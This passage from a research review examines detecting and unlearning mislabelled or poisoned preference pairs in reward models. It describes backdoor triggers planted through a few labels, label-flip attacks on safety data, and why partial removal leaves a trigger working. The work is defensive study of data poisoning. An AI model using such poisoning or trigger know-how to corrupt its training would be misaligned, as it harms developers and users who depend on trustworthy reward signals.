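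SAFER picks the features that differ most between preferred and rejected answers in a safety dataset. GPT-4o rates how relevant each feature is to safety, and SAFER keeps the 32 with the top rating. A pair gets a high score if the preferred answer activates more of the safe features and fewer of the unsafe ones than the rejected answer. SAFER flags the pairs with the lowest scores as possibly mislabeled.

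Removing the lowest 4% of about 102,000 safety pairs and retraining raised the safety score on RewardBench from 92.3% to 94.2% for a reward model with 1 billion parameters, and from 94.9% to 96.5% for one with 3 billion. Removing the same number at random gave 93.0% and 94.3%. Removing more than 4% helped less, which Shi and colleagues attribute to losing rare but informative borderline cases. When the autoencoder had no extra training on the safety data, removing 4% lowered the smaller model's score to 90.3%.

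They also simulated an attack by flipping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. With 0.5% of labels flipped, the smaller model's safety score fell to 83.1%, compared with 93.2% for the same number of random flips, and its chat score hardly changed. This shows that the ranking identifies the pairs from which the model learns safety. The result is also direct evidence that a few patterned errors harm reward models far more than random ones do.

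SAFER should catch wrong labels that favour dangerous answers, but it will miss errors unrelated to safety. It will probably also flag correct labels on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a stuck computer process. Those labels favour the helpful answer, but features associated with refusing would make that answer look unsafe. Deleting many such pairs would teach the reward model to reward needless refusals.

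A reward model's internal features can also reveal a trigger without identifying the preference pairs that introduced it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find features that make a model's preferences unstable, including cases where a single meaningless token reverses a preference. It then corrects those features instead of the training data.

### Tracing back from one bad output

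Triggers are hard to find with ordinary influence scores because a trusted set without the trigger gives almost no information about the trigger's weight. If a user or tester has found an input that sets off the trigger, the search can start from that input. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for image classifiers. It computes every training picture's influence on one misclassified test picture, then blurs, rotates or recolours the test picture, gives it a random label and computes the influences again. Poisoned training pictures lose influence under nearly every such change, while clean ones show no consistent pattern.

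Δ-Influence was tested against three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 0.25% to 1% of the training pictures poisoned. Retraining without the pictures it flagged brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases, while the next best detectors achieved this in three. It also flagged many clean pictures. When the attack added a faint pattern across the whole picture, Δ-Influence found all 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, but these made up only 13.3% of those it flagged, so about 3,300 clean pictures were removed too. For an attack called Witches' Brew, which alters pictures but not their labels, it found only 19.4% of the poisoned pictures. Removing those still stopped the attack, so a detector may not need to find most of the poisoned examples if it finds the ones that do the damage.

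False alarms also affected how well each repair worked. Retraining and fine-tuning on the retain set both removed the attacks and kept accuracy high. SCRUB and SSD also removed the attacks, but they lowered accuracy because they erased what the model had learned from the clean pictures in the forget set. A developer with an unreliable list should therefore prefer methods that only leave out the flagged examples.

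Changing labels, as Δ-Influence does, would be useless on preference data. A pair has only one other label, and switching to it reverses the pair's gradient. This multiplies every training pair's influence by the same negative number, so the training pairs that lose the most influence are those that had the most to begin with. Any improvement would have to come from altering the text, for example by removing the suspected trigger or by paraphrasing the prompt around it. Starting from a known bad training example is a poor substitute for starting from a bad output. When Li and colleagues started from known bad training examples to counter the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded every time after retraining.

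### When honest disagreement looks like error

A detector that flags unpopular labels will mostly flag honest ones. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, about 16% of honest labels would favour the less popular answer. If 5% of all labels were then reversed at random, only about a fifth of the labels that went against the majority would be errors. Even a detector that identified the majority view perfectly would therefore be wrong about four-fifths of the labels it flagged.

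*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with several judgements per pair, after leaving out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. Existing detectors react to these disputed labels as well as to planted errors. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates during training how likely each label is to be reversed. When 20% of UltraFeedback's labels were flipped at random, the estimate detected the flips with an AUC of 0.731. On 8,000 pairs with their original labels, it predicted where an independent reward model would disagree with the label, with an AUC of 0.779. The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of these original labels. Some of the labels it disagreed with are surely wrong, but the estimate can't be used to identify which.

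Deleting honest dissenting labels makes a reward model too confident, just as flipping them does. With the earlier split of 80 votes for A and 20 for B, removing half of the votes for B raises the margin from 1.39 to 2.08, and removing all of them leaves nothing in the data to limit the margin. This is worse when the dissenters share a background or values, because the model then loses their view across many prompts. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) examined minority labels in two datasets of subjective judgements other than preferences and concluded that most were valid opinions.

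*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, which developers should fix, from disagreement caused by beliefs and experience, which they should keep. Comparing annotators with each other can't separate the two. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) recommends checking whether annotators agree with themselves, which can remove spam without removing minority opinions. Honest annotators will also contradict themselves sometimes, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the same people often gave inconsistent ratings on similar prompts. Someone who clicks at random will do so on about half of repeated pairs, so enough repeats will expose them, but the check won't catch an annotator who always picks the longer answer.

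## What if only some of the wrong labels are found?

When a detector misses some of the wrong labels, a retrained reward model learns them again, so matching retraining is no longer a sensible goal. How much this matters depends on how many of the wrong labels are found and how far the errors share a pattern that a model can generalise from. Removing 70% of randomly flipped labels undoes about 70% of their harm, but removing 70% of the pairs that plant a trigger may undo very little.

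### Retraining on contaminated data

Goel and colleagues were the first to state this problem clearly. When the list of wrong labels is incomplete, extra computing time doesn't help, because the developer has to work out from the known errors how to undo the undiscovered ones. Goel and colleagues cite results from learning theory suggesting that this may be impossible when few errors are known and the corruption is subtle.

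They planted two kinds of error in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To create a trigger, they turned a few pixels white in the corner of 1% of the training pictures and gave those pictures the same label. To confuse two categories, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, and did the same with maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100. They gave each repair method a random 10% of the corrupted pictures, then 20%, and so on up to the full set. They tested on new pictures that carried the trigger or belonged to the confused categories.

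Retraining did not weaken the trigger until the developer had found about 80% of the patched pictures. In CIFAR-10, 500 training pictures (1%) were patched, so roughly 100 patched pictures among almost 50,000 were enough to keep the trigger working. SCRUB and fine-tuning on the retain set also failed, because both train on the same contaminated data. Retraining worked steadily better against the confused categories as the developer found a larger share of the wrong labels.

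SSD, the method that shrinks weights specific to the forget set, removed the trigger when given only 10% of the patched pictures. It doesn't train on the retain set, so it can't relearn the trigger from the patched pictures that were missed. It uses the whole training set to measure how important each weight normally is, but 450 missed pictures barely affect an average over 50,000.

Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. SSD also failed completely on the confused categories at every discovery rate. Goel and colleagues divided each weight's importance to the forget set by its importance to the rest of the data. A few weights had ratios as high as 800 for the trigger, but none reached 200 for the confused categories. When no weights contribute mainly to the error, SSD can't shrink any without harming the model's other predictions.

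### When there are only two labels

The closest of these experiments to preference data uses PCam, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue. Each image is labelled as showing tumour tissue or not. Goel and colleagues planted the same kind of trigger and expected one result to change because, with only two labels, methods that push a model away from the wrong label should push it towards the right one.

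As expected, SCRUB corrected much of the damage on PCam even at low discovery rates, though it had failed against the trigger on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when the list of poisoned examples was incomplete. Retraining and fine-tuning still did poorly until the developer had found most of them, and SSD still did well.

On PCam, which has two categories, SCRUB teaches a classifier the correct label for a patched image by pushing it away from the wrong one. Because the other poisoned images share the same patch, the classifier also learns to rely less on the patch in images nobody has found. With ten categories, the same push moves the classifier away from "airplane" without indicating the correct category. The effect on PCam lasted even though SCRUB used its forgetting step only in the first 200 of 1,000 training steps and spent the remaining 800 training on a retain set that still contained the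 missed poison.

Goel and colleagues planted only a trigger in PCam, so the test doesn't cover a bias in preference data, such as one toward long answers. Their confusion test wouldn't work with only two labels, because swapping half of each category would make the labels uninformative. They also chose SCRUB's main setting from eight candidates separately for each discovery rate. A developer with a reward model can avoid that tuning by flipping the wrong labels and training on the corrected ones, which also moves the model away from the wrong labels.

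### Damping that stops in time

SSD loses accuracy partly because of how Goel and colleagues chose its settings. They tried 50 combinations and favoured those that changed the most predictions on the known patched pictures. But some of these pictures really did belong to the attacker's target category, so their labels were correct, and changing those predictions requires damaging the classifier. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) identify this flaw in *Potion* and propose a better stopping rule. Their method shrinks a few weights, measures how often the classifier agrees with the labels on the known patched pictures, and repeats with more weights until that rate has dropped to a fifth of its starting value.

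They avoid using accuracy on the retain set as a warning sign, because a successful repair lowers it. The retain set still contains the missed pictures with their wrong labels. When the trigger stops working, the classifier no longer predicts those labels, so its measured accuracy falls. A developer repairing a reward model has the same problem with pairwise accuracy on the remaining training pairs.

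Potion also changes how SSD measures a weight's importance, to avoid the extreme ratios that make SSD shrink useful weights. Averaged over both CIFAR datasets, three amounts of poison and ten discovery rates, Potion healed 93.7% of the damage, on a scale where 100% is a classifier retrained without poison. SSD healed 83.4% and retraining on the retain set 40.7%, while the unrepaired classifier scored 18.2%. Potion lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 5.7 for SSD. Even when the developer knew of only one patched picture, Potion healed 68% on average, though results varied a lot. On CIFAR-10, Potion took 11 seconds, compared with 141 for retraining.

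Potion's importance measure should suit reward models. It uses the gradient of the size of the model's output, without the loss, so it can still detect errors that the model has learned well. An earlier version squared the output's size before taking the gradient. Squaring would make the measure depend on the arbitrary zero point of the reward scores, so adding ten points to every answer would change which weights look important. Without squaring, adding those points doesn't affect Potion's measure as long as the scores keep their sign.

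The stopping rule would need adjusting. A reward model that no longer responds to the trigger still ranks the two answers by their other qualities. If the attacker planted pairs of nearly equal answers, a fully repaired model would agree with about half of the planted labels. A search that continues until agreement falls to a fifth would keep shrinking weights and damage the model.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* reports that RELOAD, the method for data the developer has already deleted, corrected a CIFAR-10 classifier when the developer had found only 10 of 100 patched pictures. This is puzzling because RELOAD ends by fine-tuning on the retain set, which still contained the other 90 and should have brought the trigger back. Perhaps 90 pictures are too few to restore it during fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, a method called Bad Teacher did better than RELOAD, although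 Goel and colleagues had found Bad Teacher ineffective against triggers until most of the poison was known. The disagreement suggests that tuning and training length affect these results a good deal, so RELOAD needs a repeat test before anyone relies on it.

### Why a few triggers are enough

Discovery rate alone can't explain why retraining fails against a trigger when 70% of the corrupted examples are found but makes steady progress against confused categories. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) add regularity as a second dimension. They suggest measuring it by training models on some of the corrupted examples and checking how often those models give the wrong label to corrupted examples they haven't seen. This should happen rarely for random mislabelling and nearly every time for a trigger.

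The effect of the missed examples depends on whether the errors share a pattern. A classifier that trains on 50 patched pictures labelled "airplane" learns a rule that covers every patched picture, including those the developer removed, so removing half of the patched pictures leaves the rule in place. A classifier that trains on 50 randomly mislabelled pictures can memorise each mistake without changing its answer on any other picture. Removing half of the random errors therefore removes about half of the harm.

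A trigger survives partly because its errors are regular, but also because no clean example contradicts it. Annotators who favour long answers also make very regular errors, but many clean pairs in which the shorter answer won contradict them. The three corruption types that Schoepf and colleagues test (random mislabelling, two confused categories and a trigger) differ in both respects, so their experiments can't separate the two causes. In preference data, it helps to check both whether the errors share a pattern and whether clean pairs contradict it.

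### An example with 1,000 planted pairs

Suppose a dataset of 100,000 preference pairs contains 1,000 wrong labels. The developer finds 700, deletes those pairs and retrains the reward model. In every case below, the better answer should score 2 points higher, so 88% of honest judges would choose it.

If the wrong labels are random flips, they reduce the fitted lead from 2 to 1.93, which hardly matters. Deleting 700 of them brings the lead back to 1.98, recovering about 70% of the loss.

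Now suppose the 1,000 labels come from annotators who chose a long answer over a better one, and that 2,000 clean pairs offer the same kind of choice. The better answer's lead on such pairs is only 0.35. Deleting 700 wrong labels raises it to 1.19, which recovers half of the loss. Much of this recovery comes from the clean pairs, because their influence grows as the wrong labels are removed.

Suppose the attacker's trigger is a code word that appears only in the prompts of the planted pairs. The code word alone would raise the scores of both answers equally, so the relevant feature is the combination of the code word and the attacker's kind of answer. Suppose also that the reward model is linear, with the same weak penalty on large weights as before (λ = 1), and that the clean pairs fix all its other weights. Training then adds 6.96 points to the attacker's answer whenever the code word is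 present, so an answer that should lose by 2 points wins by 4.96. After the developer deletes 700 planted pairs and retrains, it still wins by 3.91, which means the repair has undone 15% of the damage.

Flipping the 700 labels gives a very different result. The table shows the attacker's lead on prompts with the code word, so a negative number means the better answer wins.

| Planted pairs found | Lead after deleting them | Lead after flipping them |
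| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.96 | 4.96 |
| 100 | 4.87 | 2.15 |
| 500 | 4.35 | −0.01 |
| 700 | 3.91 | −0.85 |
| 900 | 2.95 | −2.20 |
| 990 | 0.90 | −4.38 |

The two answers tie only after 996 of the 1,000 pairs are deleted, or about 500 are flipped. Flipping 100 pairs lowers the attacker's lead as much as deleting about 960. After a deletion, all the remaining labels on prompts with the code word still favour the attacker, so only the penalty limits the weight. Flipped pairs supply the opposing evidence that the clean data lacks. This also explains why SCRUB succeeded on PCam.

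Flipping almost all of the wrong labels makes the reward model score the better answer higher above the worse one than it should. Training on labels between 0 and 1 would avoid this.

The exact thresholds depend on the assumptions. With a penalty ten times as strong, deletion would need to reach 960 pairs instead of 996. A reward model that makes a single pass over its data might learn less from 300 planted pairs than this calculation implies, because its training ends before the weights settle. Either way, deletion leaves the remaining evidence for the trigger unopposed, while flipping adds evidence against it.

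Flipping relies on the missed pairs resembling the found ones. Goel and colleagues gave their methods a random sample of the corrupted data, as a developer would get by carefully checking a random part of the dataset. A detector, however, returns the errors that are easiest to detect. If the attacker used two code words and the detector found only the pairs with one of them, the other code word would still work after those pairs were flipped.

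The developer also won't know that 300 planted pairs remain. Checking 1,000 random pairs from the retain set by hand would turn up about three of them, which are easy to overlook among ordinary disagreements. Tracing a known failure to its source can be unreliable too. Li, Li and colleagues found in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* that even advanced influence functions often failed to connect a poisoned test example with particular groups of poisoned training data.

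A better check is to retrain on the retain set and score the 700 deleted pairs with the new model. If the errors were random, the model should order most of those pairs correctly. If it still scores the attacker's answer higher in nearly all of them, more planted pairs are probably still in the retain set. The same result would appear if the detector had flagged correct labels by mistake, so someone needs to read a sample of the 700 pairs first.

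### Moving the error into neurons that can be deleted

When the list of wrong labels is incomplete, the missed ones remain in the retain set, so training on it can bring the error back. Without that training, however, the model may lose accuracy and never regain it. REM still trains on the contaminated data, but in a way meant to control where in the network the error ends up.

It first adds new, randomly initialised neurons to the trained network. It then applies negative preference optimization (NPO), the self-limiting form of gradient ascent, to the original part of the network, using only the known corrupted examples, until that part predicts the wrong label for fewer than 20% of them. Accuracy on other examples drops at this stage.

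REM next trains the enlarged network on the full dataset, including the known corrupted examples with their wrong labels. Each example passes through all the original neurons and a fixed fifth of the new ones. Each ordinary example has its own randomly chosen fifth, while the known corrupted examples all share one. NPO keeps pushing the error out of the original neurons, so the network can most easily store it in the shared group of new neurons. At the end, REM deletes all the new neurons.

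Schoepf and colleagues checked that the error moves into the added neurons. With half of the patched pictures known, the original part of the network at first gave the attacker's label to 99% of the patched pictures. After five passes it did so for about 10%, which is chance level for ten categories, while the network with the added neurons still responded to the trigger.

Missed examples are harder to steer because REM assigns each one a random fifth, which overlaps the shared group by only about a fifth on average. Schoepf and colleagues also tried an ideal version of REM that assigned the groups using a complete list of the corrupted examples. It did only slightly better than the real version.

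They compared REM with other methods on three kinds of corruption, each affecting 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures: random wrong labels, labels confused between two categories, and a trigger. The table averages the results over all three kinds and over ten discovery rates from 10% to 100%. "Corrected" is the share of corrupted training pictures that get their true label after the repair. The combined score is this share times the accuracy on clean test pictures, calculated for each experiment and then averaged. The last column repeats the comparison with a vision transformer on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. All figures are percentages.

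| Method | Corrected | Clean accuracy | Combined | Combined, transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| NPO | 64.8 | 87.6 | 56.4 | 65.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 | 55.5 | 67.1 |
| Retraining | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 49.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 54.1 |
| SCRUB | 47.1 | 90.7 | 42.7 | 55.3 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 | 36.2 | not available |
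| No repair | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 | 51.0 |

The methods fail in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Retraining, fine-tuning and SCRUB lose their effect when the list of wrong labels is incomplete, most abruptly for the trigger. Potion does well against the trigger but ruins the classifier when the errors are random, because no small set of weights holds those errors and Potion keeps shrinking more weights. Gradient ascent also does worse on random errors. Example-tied dropout, the training method that inspired REM, gives each example its own neurons during training and switches them off afterwards. This discards individually memorised mistakes but leaves a trigger in the neurons that all examples share.

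This table makes retraining look worse than it would be for most practical purposes. The "corrected" column is measured on the training pictures, where a missed random error counts as a failure even if it has no effect on new pictures. Suppose a retrained classifier memorised every missed random error and gave the true label to 90% of the pictures removed from its training set. Its score would average about 50% over the ten discovery rates, although its answers on new pictures might be nearly as good as those of a clean classifier. Schoepf and colleagues chose this measure because random errors have little effect on results for test pictures. It is useful for studying memorisation, but a developer repairing a reward model cares about how the model scores new answers.

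REM's lead is more convincing because it held across several set-ups with the same settings. On Imagenette, a small set of larger photographs, with only 100 corrupted pictures, REM had a combined score of 61.0, compared with 54.5 for SCRUB and 51.5 for retraining. Gradient ascent dropped to 38.1, so the order of the other methods is much less stable. The results also depend on network size. The CIFAR-10 results in the table come from a network at half its normal capacity. At full capacity, REM corrected 65.4% of the corrupted pictures and had a combined score of 59.7, compared with 40.4 for retraining. A larger network has more room to memorise individual errors, which could make language models harder to repair in this way.

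For preference data, REM's first stage may matter more than its added neurons. NPO pushes a reward model away from the wrong label and so towards the right one. If a trigger links the wrong labels, this correction should spread to the missed pairs. Flipping the known labels has the same effect without adding neurons. REM would be more useful for pairs with no correct label to restore, but Schoepf and colleagues allowed it up to ten passes, which is too many to save time over retraining a reward model.

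### When even a complete list isn't enough

Unlearning can fail even when every planted example has been found. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods all of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the original training time. None matched retraining across the attacks, which covered image classifiers and a small language model.

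The language-model test is more relevant here. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, on 25,000 film reviews to judge whether each was positive or negative. They chose "Disney" as the trigger and flipped the labels of all 355 training reviews that contained it. After ten passes of training, they tried to remove the attack with one further pass. None of the six methods they report, including fine-tuning and gradient ascent, removed it while keeping the model as accurate as a retrained one. Retraining only the last three layers left the model unable to produce correct answers.

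Fine-tuning had no relevant examples to learn from, because the retain set contained no reviews that mentioned Disney. Pawelczyk and colleagues observed the same problem directly in a simple linear regression, where the updates from clean examples were almost at right angles to the change needed to remove the poison. They also found that removing poisoned examples requires a larger change to the weights than removing the same number of random clean ones, which is a problem for any method with a small compute budget.

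Their results are consistent with SSD's success in the earlier trigger tests. They tested SSD only on image classifiers, against attacks that altered the pictures subtly and left no common visible mark. They attribute SSD's failure to that difference. The Disney attack does have a common mark, but they don't report SSD's result on it.

Another of their attacks adds random noise to inputs and leaves the labels unchanged. It tests whether an auditor can detect traces of the noise after unlearning. On GPT-2, at a threshold where guessing would identify 10% of the noisy examples, the auditor identified 11.9% before unlearning and the same share after fine-tuning. Such traces matter for privacy, but they don't mean the model still gives wrong answers.

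Clean data can make up for an incomplete repair when it counteracts the damage. In a third attack, on CIFAR-10, Pawelczyk and colleagues distorted 750 training pictures to lower overall accuracy. The poisoned classifier scored 81.7%, ten passes of fine-tuning raised this to 87.7%, and the retrained model scored 89.2%. Fine-tuning recovered about four fifths of the loss because the remaining pictures covered the same categories that the attack had damaged.

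The Disney attack also had a simple remedy, flipping the 355 labels back, but none of the methods used it. Each film review in this dataset is either positive or negative, so this would have given the model correct examples containing the trigger word. Unlearning benchmarks usually rule this out because they are designed for cases where the developer knows which examples are bad but not their correct labels.

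## What has been tried on reward models themselves?

In the closest thing to a direct test, Liu and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn preference pairs from trained reward models. The chatbots they then fine-tuned with those models gave clearly better answers. But the pairs were only suspected errors, and Liu and colleagues never retrained a reward model without them, so the experiment can't show whether unlearning matches retraining. Other researchers have recently either retrained the reward model on adjusted data or applied unlearning to the policy.

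### From a bad answer to the pairs behind it

Liu and colleagues started with a trained chatbot and no list of wrong labels. They set aside 500 prompts, had the chatbot answer them, and scored the answers with a public reward model, separate from the one used to train the chatbot. They chose a passing score by having people sort 50 of the answers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Between 24% and 29% of the answers fell below that score, depending on the model and the task.

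The next step is to find the preference pairs responsible for each failure. Liu and colleagues reason that the policy gives a bad answer because the reward model scores it highly, and that some training pairs must have taught the reward model to do so. The search treats the last layer as a linear reward model, in which an answer has features and a training pair has feature differences. It looks for nearby pairs whose differences average out to the bad answer's features. Call the averaging weights ω₁ to ωₙ (none is negative, and they add up to 1) and the pairs' margins d₁ to dₙ. Then

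score of the bad answer = ω₁d₁ + ω₂d₂ + … + ωₙdₙ.

If no average matches exactly, the search uses the closest point that an average can reach. It adds pairs one at a time, nearest first, until there are enough. For each reward model, it selected about 840 to 1,070 pairs, which is roughly 2% of the training data, or seven pairs for every bad answer.

In one of their examples, a user with a job interview at a coffee shop wanted to look professional, and the chatbot suggested leggings or high-rise jeans. The search traced this partly to a pair in which someone had asked for casual, comfortable trousers and the preferred answer recommended leggings. That label may well be right, and it did harm only because the reward model applied it to a different question.

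Another weakness is that the pairs the search identifies as responsible depend partly on an arbitrary zero point, because it compares the features of one answer with the differences between two. Suppose one feature is length, and the bad answer has 300 words. The search then favours pairs in which the preferred answer was 300 words longer than the rejected one. If the network instead measured length relative to an average of 300 words, the same answer would have a length of zero, and the search would favour pairs of equal length. Both networks rank all answers identically, and training on preference pairs does not favour either network.

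Liu and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the suspect examples they had chosen, without training on the retain set to preserve the rest of the reward model's behaviour. They then fine-tuned the policy, raising its score under the altered reward model on the prompts that had produced bad answers. On the other prompts, a penalty kept the policy close to its previous behaviour.

### Did unlearning cause the improvement?

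The experiments used OPT-1.3B and Pythia-2.8B for dialogue, and Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B for summaries. These models are all small or old by today's standards. The dialogue data came from HH-RLHF and the summary data from TL;DR. Each policy first went through ordinary RLHF, with either PPO or ReMax as the reinforcement learning algorithm, and then through the repair. The table shows the percentage of new test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to the supervised fine-tuned model's.

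| Task and model | PPO | PPO, then repair | ReMax | ReMax, then repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue, OPT-1.3B | 68.0 | 78.5 | 66.9 | 76.1 |
| Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B | 67.5 | 76.5 | 66.8 | 80.1 |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 70.4 | 79.2 | 71.2 | 80.4 |
| Summaries, Llama-2-7B | 68.4 | 72.5 | 67.9 | 78.1 |

In each task, the public reward model that had flagged the bad answers also graded the final ones. This is a weak test, because the repair targeted the answers that model had flagged. But the answers probably did improve, because win rates judged by GPT-4, which had no part in the flagging, rose by 9.3 points on average, about the same as the 9.0 points measured with the public reward models.

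I'm less sure that unlearning was the reason. GPT-4 preferred the new policy to the old one 73% to 81% of the time on the prompts that had produced bad answers, and 69% to 75% of the time on all 500 prompts. Liu and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign of slight harm to the answers that were already good. But bad answers made up only about a quarter of the total, so the new policy must also have won 67% to 74% of the time on the remaining prompts, where the penalty should have kept it close to the old one. An improvement that broad doesn't look like the removal of a few specific errors. Some of it may have come from training the policy for longer. A control run with the same fine-tuning and the original reward model would test this, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

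When Liu and colleagues left out the penalty, GPT-4 preferred the new policy on 84% to 92% of the prompts that had gone badly, but on only 32% to 46% of all prompts. By the same arithmetic, the new policy won 13% to 29% of the time on prompts where the old answers had been good. They attribute this to overfitting, which is plausible because the policy was training on fewer than 150 prompts. Damage to the reward model could have had the same effect. Its pairwise accuracy before and after unlearning would help distinguish the two explanations, but they don't report it.

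They use the altered reward model only on prompts that had gone badly because, they write, it may have become worse for other prompts. That may be good enough for patching one chatbot, but a developer who wants to train the next chatbot with the repaired reward model needs it to work on every prompt.

One of the two reasons Liu and colleagues give for not retraining is the computation it takes. They point out that unlearning uses only about 2% of the pairs, but they report no run times, and the 2% doesn't include the search. For every bad answer, the search solves an optimization problem over the whole preference dataset. By their analysis, the worst-case time for that problem grows about elevenfold when the dataset doubles.

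Their other reason is that deleting a pair would also remove its good effects on other prompts. This makes sense for the pair about casual trousers, but a label that is simply wrong has no good effects to protect. The dialogue data does contain such labels. In one pair that Liu and colleagues show, the rejected answer, about learning to sell on Amazon, was more specific and useful than the preferred one. They didn't flip any labels deliberately, though, so we can't tell what share of the pairs they unlearned had wrong labels, or whether ascent corrected them.

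### What retraining on reweighted pairs achieves

In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet retrained a reward model to try to correct a patterned error, its bias towards long and heavily formatted answers. They first trained Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, for one pass over 74,508 preference pairs. They then worked out which pairs encouraged the bias, changed the weight of every pair accordingly, and trained again from the original starting point.

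RM-Bench, the test used to measure the bias, has three versions of each comparison. In the Easy version, the better answer is also longer or more heavily formatted. In the Normal version, both answers have the same style, and in the Hard version, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The first reward model got 87.6% of Easy comparisons right but only 42.4% of Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

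The weights come from a relative of the influence function that avoids the Hessian. Wang and colleagues drew 400 slightly different versions of the trained reward model, all of which still fitted the training data well, and recorded each version's loss on every training pair and on each part of RM-Bench. If the versions that fit a certain pair better also do better on Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should help with Hard comparisons in general. In symbols, a pair's susceptibility is

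−covariance(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss),

and a positive value means that more weight on the pair would raise the benchmark loss. Wang and colleagues then solved for the smallest set of weight changes that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss by chosen amounts.

The calculation gave 5.3% of the pairs a negative weight, which amounts to gradient ascent on those pairs. Wang and colleagues flipped their labels instead. When the model has already learned a label, flipping it produces a stronger update than gradient ascent does.

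The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark. The second set of weights came from a finer calculation that treated chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question separately.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
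| Reweighted by subject | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

The first reweighting closed 62% of the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard comparisons. Accuracy fell on Easy comparisons by about as much as it rose on Hard ones, and it fell slightly on Normal comparisons, where style can't help. The reward model relied less on style but got no better at judging content. The gap disappeared on chat questions, with 65.5% accuracy on Easy and 65.9% on Hard, but hardly changed on code.

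These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to compute the weights and to measure the result. RewardBench 2 isn't a fully independent check either, because they also looked at it when choosing their settings.

The first reweighting had a side effect that matters for anyone who deletes or flips pairs on suspicion. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy version of RM-Bench's harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Wang and colleagues traced most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Nearly all of these pairs came from a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, so the labels look mostly right. But they also favored longer answers, and the reweighting cut their average weight to 0.27 and flipped 27% of them. When Wang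 and colleagues reset these weights to 1 and retrained, accuracy fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the improvement on Hard comparisons remained. A detector for length bias would probably flag the same pairs.

Retraining wasn't clearly better than a repair that avoids it. Wang and colleagues compare their results with SteerRM, which leaves the reward model's weights unchanged and suppresses features linked to formatting each time the model scores an answer. SteerRM's best gain on Hard comparisons was 10.3 points in its main version and 13.2 when RM-Bench was used to choose the features, compared with 14.2 for reweighting. The comparison is rough because the two methods ran on different reward models. It also concerns a style bias, which may be unusually easy to find and suppress inside a network.

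New data can help far more than either. Wang and colleagues quote results for two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on the Skywork pairs they used and the other on a curated set of 26 million. The first gets 49.3% of Hard comparisons right and the second 86.5%. The second dataset is more than 300 times as large, so the improvement can't all be due to careful curation.

Computing the weights took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and every new set of targets needs a full retraining. The weights can be reused to some extent. Those from the 9-billion-parameter model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. Pairs that are bad for one reward model are apparently bad for closely related models too, which would help a developer who has to repair several models trained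 on the same data.

### Unlearning answers in the policy

Unlearning can also be applied directly to a language model, without a reward model. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Unlearning to Align (U2A), a method for developers who have many bad answers and few good ones. The researchers fine-tuned language models to imitate a mixture of preferred and rejected answers, then tried to remove the influence of most of the rejected ones. They also retrained each model without those answers, which makes this one of the few comparisons between unlearning and retraining on language models of a useful size.

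The table shows the average score that a separate reward model assigned to Llama 3.1 8B's answers. Higher is better, and scores can be compared only within a column.

| Method | SafeRLHF | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | −19.8 | −5.0 |
| Retraining | −17.9 | −3.3 |
| Ordinary gradient ascent | −18.0 | −4.8 |
| Gradient ascent with U2A | −7.6 | 1.1 |
| DPO | −7.2 | −0.3 |

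Ordinary gradient ascent nearly matched retraining on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, but produced only 14% of retraining's improvement on UltraFeedback. With the older Llama 2 7B, it produced 59% of the improvement on SafeRLHF and 35% on UltraFeedback. Because the results vary so widely, a developer would find it hard to predict how well the method will work on a new dataset.

U2A chooses which answers to forget by estimating how much forgetting each one would raise the reward score, and it gives the most useful ones more weight. Feng and colleagues did this because forgetting rejected answers doesn't always help. When they unlearned random groups of 32 answers, some groups improved the model and others made it worse. This is unsurprising, since a preference label only compares two answers, and the rejected one may still be good.

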